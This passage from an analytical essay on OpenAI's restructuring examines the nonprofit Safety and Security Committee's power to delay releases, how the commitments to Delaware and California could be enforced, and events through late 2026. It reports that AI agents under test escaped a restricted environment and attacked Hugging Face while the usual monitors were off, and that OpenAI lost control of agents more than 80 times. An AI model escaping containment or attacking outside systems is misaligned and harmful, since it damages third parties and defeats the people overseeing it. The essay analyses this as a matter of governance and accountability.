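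If two members agree with him, the committee can order the PBC to hold the model back without showing that the model crossed any threshold. The PBC's directors can't lawfully refuse because the delay is too expensive. They could argue that releasing the model serves the mission, perhaps by helping people defend their computer networks, or that the dispute isn't really about safety. The approval contract should let the committee prevail, but that depends on the contract's wording, which is unpublished.

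If the PBC released the model anyway, the nonprofit could sue under the contract or dismiss the PBC's directors. But eight of the nonprofit's nine directors in October 2025 were also PBC directors, so the people deciding whether to act would include those who had defied the committee. A board can also ordinarily replace the members of its committees. The nonprofit must notify the attorneys general before any material change to this committee's authority, but the published terms include nothing about replacing its members.

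If Jennings or Bonta knew about the dispute, they could then sue the nonprofit's directors for failing the mission. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the attorneys general when the committee and the company disagree about a model. They might hear about it at one of their regular meetings, held every quarter with senior PBC staff and twice a year with members of a nonprofit board committee, but by then the public might have been using the model for weeks. Whitmer saw the meetings as a minimum and thought OpenAI would find it hard to refuse requests for more, so the attorneys general could reduce this risk by asking about disputed releases as they happen.

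The most likely failure is that Kolter never learns of a worrying test result, and so can't form an opinion on it. He has a right to see what the PBC's directors see, but the result may never reach them.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the terms

The California memorandum sets no fine for a breach, and Jennings's announcement mentions none. A court could probably order OpenAI to comply, but the attorneys general would first have to sue and persuade a judge.

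Bonta has the simpler case because he has a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and OpenAI has accepted the authority of the San Francisco court. His promise not to object also depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so he could revisit it if the company misled him. But OpenAI's named party to the agreement is the nonprofit, so if the PBC misbehaved, Bonta might have to sue the nonprofit for failing to control it.

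Whitmer thought Jennings could sue for breach of her Statement as well. A safer basis for a suit would be the duty that the nonprofit's directors owe to its mission. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a remark that Not for Private Gain quoted.

Shareholders with at least 2 percent of the PBC might sue too. Whitmer argued that the safety and security clause gives them a better chance than shareholders in other public benefit corporations have, since the directors can't defend themselves by saying they were balancing interests. But few investors would go to court to make a company earn less. The nonprofit is the obvious exception, but its board would have to approve the lawsuit, and most of the board's members help run the PBC.

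### Reactions to the deal

In a statement from his office, Senator Chris Coons said the agreement kept a nonprofit in control while giving OpenAI the flexibility to compete, and that it reinforced Delaware's lead in corporate governance. Governor Matt Meyer praised its "critical safety guardrails" and was proud that OpenAI would stay a Delaware company, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

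The deal followed a review of more than a year, though Musk's lawyer called it a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a better objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Stronger formal powers would not change that if the same directors were unwilling to use them.

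The experts and advocates quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* also focused on the people involved. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the terms, but that much depended on who its members were and how close they were to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in letting the same people serve on both boards.

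Lovely judged the outcome a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. Mowshowitz called the financial side theft but was "reasonably happy" with the control provisions. He expected OpenAI's leaders to keep trying to weaken those provisions.

Not for Private Gain considered the deal a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to the charity's mission. Its main objection was the loss of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Under a new agreement announced with the restructuring, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after AGI, which its old contract had excluded. Whitmer questioned how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it doesn't control. The committee might still block an unsafe release, but it has no clear power to decide who should profit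 from models that are safe to release.

A member of the 80,000 Hours audience suggested that the new structure might be better than the old one, because the nonprofit's complete control had not been real and its directors might take narrower, explicit powers more seriously. Whitmer said this was "not a crazy reaction". He thought the two attorneys general were now clearly treating OpenAI as a charity they had to regulate, which had been in doubt a year before.

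## How the terms have been tested since October 2025

### The record after eleven months

The public can't check most of what OpenAI promised. In September, Not for Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the 20 commitments in the two states' agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the nonprofit's hold on the Class N shares, and "potentially noncompliant" on three. It presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Two commitments were not yet due, and the group found partial compliance on one and too little information to judge another. It found no definite breach.

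The table shows the public record on the main terms in September 2026.

| Commitment | Public record |
|---|---|
| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee sits only on the nonprofit's board | Kolter remains chair and sits only on that board |
| Second director who serves only the nonprofit, by October 28, 2026 | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Committee's power to halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
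| Yearly public report on the mission | None by early September, with the first due in late October |
| Contract giving the committee an approval right | Unpublished |
| Staff and resources for the nonprofit | No known staff for overseeing the PBC |
| Regular meetings with the attorneys general | Nothing on their dates or subjects |
| Yearly training for directors on both boards | Nothing |

Christiano was appointed about seven weeks before the deadline. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models, while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee, and would attend the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's terms but not a literal reading of California's, under which an existing director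 must leave the PBC's board. It would be odd for Bonta to insist on the literal reading, since a newcomer is probably more independent of the company than a director who has just left its board.

Christiano has also written that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). If the committee's other members have stayed and it decides by majority, his arrival makes it easier to stop a release. With Christiano's support, Kolter needs the vote of only one of the three members who also sit on the PBC's board, instead of two.

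The two boards still largely overlap. In July, OpenAI added two directors to both: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Including Christiano, the nonprofit has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board.

Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers. *Not for Private Gain* listed commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the PBC's nine directors. If such ties disqualified a director, only three would be independent, two short of the majority that OpenAI promised. But the PBC's board decides who counts as independent, and under a narrow definition only Altman, an employee, would not. OpenAI can therefore probably meet this commitment formally, whatever its directors' business interests.

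### How the committee has used its power

In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real. But the testimony that Not for Private Gain quoted does not include dates, reasons or the names of the models. The committee was already at work in 2024, so the delays may have come before the commitments. It is also unclear how long the delays lasted. A company might readily accept a delay of a few days but resist one that forced it to give up a major release.

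The committee's members are part-time, and they seem to have little help. The nonprofit hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it has announced work on grants and general operations, and as of September it had no chief executive. Not for Private Gain therefore rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant with its promise to give the nonprofit the people and resources it needs. The agreement governing this support is unpublished, so the PBC may be lending staff to the committee without disclosing it.

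Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified in May. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said that the PBC "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role, since the question was about research, but "grantmaking organization" is still a strange description of a charity whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

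The nonprofit has started slowly as a grantmaker. In March it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is less than 1 percent of its assets. A private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent a year, but the commitments set no minimum for the nonprofit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

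Not for Private Gain called this the most significant test yet of the terms, because it involved the one area the restructuring had left fully under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's staff had to decide how to test a powerful model, how closely to supervise it and when to stop. The group argued that the attack was foreseeable. On June 27, responders at OpenAI linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After another problem on July 4, the company resumed this kind of testing within three days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its usual monitors had not been running on the tests.

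The group concluded that OpenAI may have broken the safety and security clause. That would be hard to prove, because the clause controls what the PBC's directors may consider, and employees seem to have made most of these decisions. Nothing public shows that a director weighed shareholders' interests against safety. The staff may have misjudged the danger, which would be a serious failure but not a breach of the clause. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so companies with different structures have made related mistakes.

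The incident is better evidence of the gap in the committee's powers, since the published terms let it halt a release but these models were still inside the company. The committee also may not have known about the problem. Not for Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, and asked OpenAI to disclose this in the mission report. InternetUA reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 11.

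OpenAI has accepted that the attack was serious, calling it a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. It said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. On August 18, it promised to add new safeguards and to slow training while it did so. In the statements that Not for Private Gain quoted, OpenAI does not concede a breach of the commitments.

OpenAI also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. It had last updated the rules in April 2025, before the restructuring, and they did not mention the committee's power to halt a release or specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest level. OpenAI had promised to add those safeguards before any model reached that level. But according to Not for Private Gain, it assigned its next major model, Astra, to that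 level for cybersecurity without having done so. OpenAI did pause much of the work on Astra until it could meet stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra in early September.

The group saw this as improvisation, and it is right about the timing. But none of the 20 commitments requires OpenAI to keep the Preparedness Framework current. Only the committee could have delayed Astra on those grounds, by refusing to approve its release until OpenAI had finished updating the framework.

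In May 2026, OpenAI had also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and California's AI safety law, SB 53. It applies mainly to models that outsiders use, so it would not have covered much of the testing that led to the attack. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million each time it violates this framework. Not for Private Gain worried that OpenAI would now treat the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework as optional.

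### Delaware's subpoena

On November 2, 2026, Baker reported in Spotlight Delaware that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the subpoena invokes the 2025 commitments. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse anyone of a breach.

Jennings also did not need the commitments to question OpenAI. On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the same attack, although Alabama has no agreement with the company and does not supervise its charity.

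Because the Delaware Attorney General represents the charity's beneficiaries, she has a reason to ask whether the nonprofit's directors did their duty. To find out, she could demand the committee's minutes, the approval contract and any warnings that reached Kolter before July. If the directors knew about the earlier problems and did nothing, she could sue them. If nobody told them, she could press the nonprofit to demand better reporting from the PBC or to replace the PBC's directors.

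How much the commitments matter depends on who is attorney general. Delaware elects its attorney general, and a successor who cared less about AI could leave the commitments in place but never enforce them.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta went further. His office opened an investigation in September and had served an investigative subpoena by October 2, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16, he announced a lawsuit against the nonprofit and the PBC.

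In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accused OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. He blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also wrote that OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

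The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its opening allegations concern danger to the public and misleading statements about safety, and do not mention the memorandum Bonta signed with OpenAI in 2025.

The two statutes let Bonta sue the PBC directly and seek civil penalties, which would have been harder under the memorandum. He can also try to show that OpenAI endangered or misled the public, without first having to prove what its directors were thinking when they made safety decisions.

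If the court orders the nonprofit to pay penalties, the money will come from charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting. He could avoid this by collecting from the PBC alone.

The complaint is also evidence about how well the memorandum works. Bonta accused OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI may have a good answer, such as the danger of disclosing security flaws it has not yet fixed. But the memorandum entitles Bonta's office to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. If he still needed subpoenas and then a lawsuit to learn how many incidents there had been, he was not getting the information he wanted from those meetings.

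In the complaint, Bonta quoted a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he attributed to current and former employees. The warning closely matches what Christiano wrote when he joined the nonprofit's board, so Bonta appears to be using a director's words against the nonprofit. This passage may embarrass OpenAI more than any other in the complaint.

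### Musk's trial

In a letter dated April 6, before Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the two attorneys general to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in Musk's efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Both offices were investigating OpenAI by November.

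The restructuring was still in place in September, four months after Kolter and Taylor testified, and the nonprofit still held its Class N shares. The trial helped people check the commitments by making public Kolter's account of the two delays and Taylor's description of the nonprofit. Without Musk's lawsuit, the public would know almost nothing about how the committee has used its power.

### The planned stock market listing

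OpenAI said on June 8 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's draft before investors see it. People familiar with the plan expected a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to Xinhua (2026). A few days later, a group of states began investigating OpenAI over possible harm to ChatGPT's users, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, OpenAI's finance chief told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

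An IPO does not by itself end the nonprofit's control, which rests on the Class N shares. OpenAI could not weaken those shares to please investors without the nonprofit's approval and notice to the attorneys general. Not for Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's approval contract will both survive the listing. It also wants the nonprofit to publish any approvals it gives.

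Issuing new shares reduces the nonprofit's stake, which weakens its protection against other shareholders who want to remove directors. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26 percent to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion, and Microsoft's fell from 27 percent to about 23 percent. The remaining shareholders would have about 55 percent, so they would still need Microsoft's help to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director. That would change if OpenAI issued further shares amounting to more than a quarter of the company, or if the nonprofit or Microsoft sold enough of theirs.

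OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5 percent stake. It has not explained whether its own contribution would come from new or existing shares. At the March valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. Not for Private Gain warned that the stake might come out of the nonprofit's holding, which would impose a cost on the charity but not on the other shareholders.

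A stock market listing would make it easier to enforce the commitment not to put profit ahead of the mission on safety decisions. Shareholders now need a 2 percent stake to sue, which is worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. For a listed company, section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lowers the threshold to $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2 percent. An advocacy group with one rich supporter could afford that stake, and could sue the PBC's directors if it had evidence that they had broken the commitment.

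That evidence might also become easier to find. OpenAI must publish its filing before it can sell shares to the public, and securities rules require companies to describe their directors' independence and their most important contracts. The public may get to read the committee's approval contract if OpenAI's lawyers decide it is important enough to investors.
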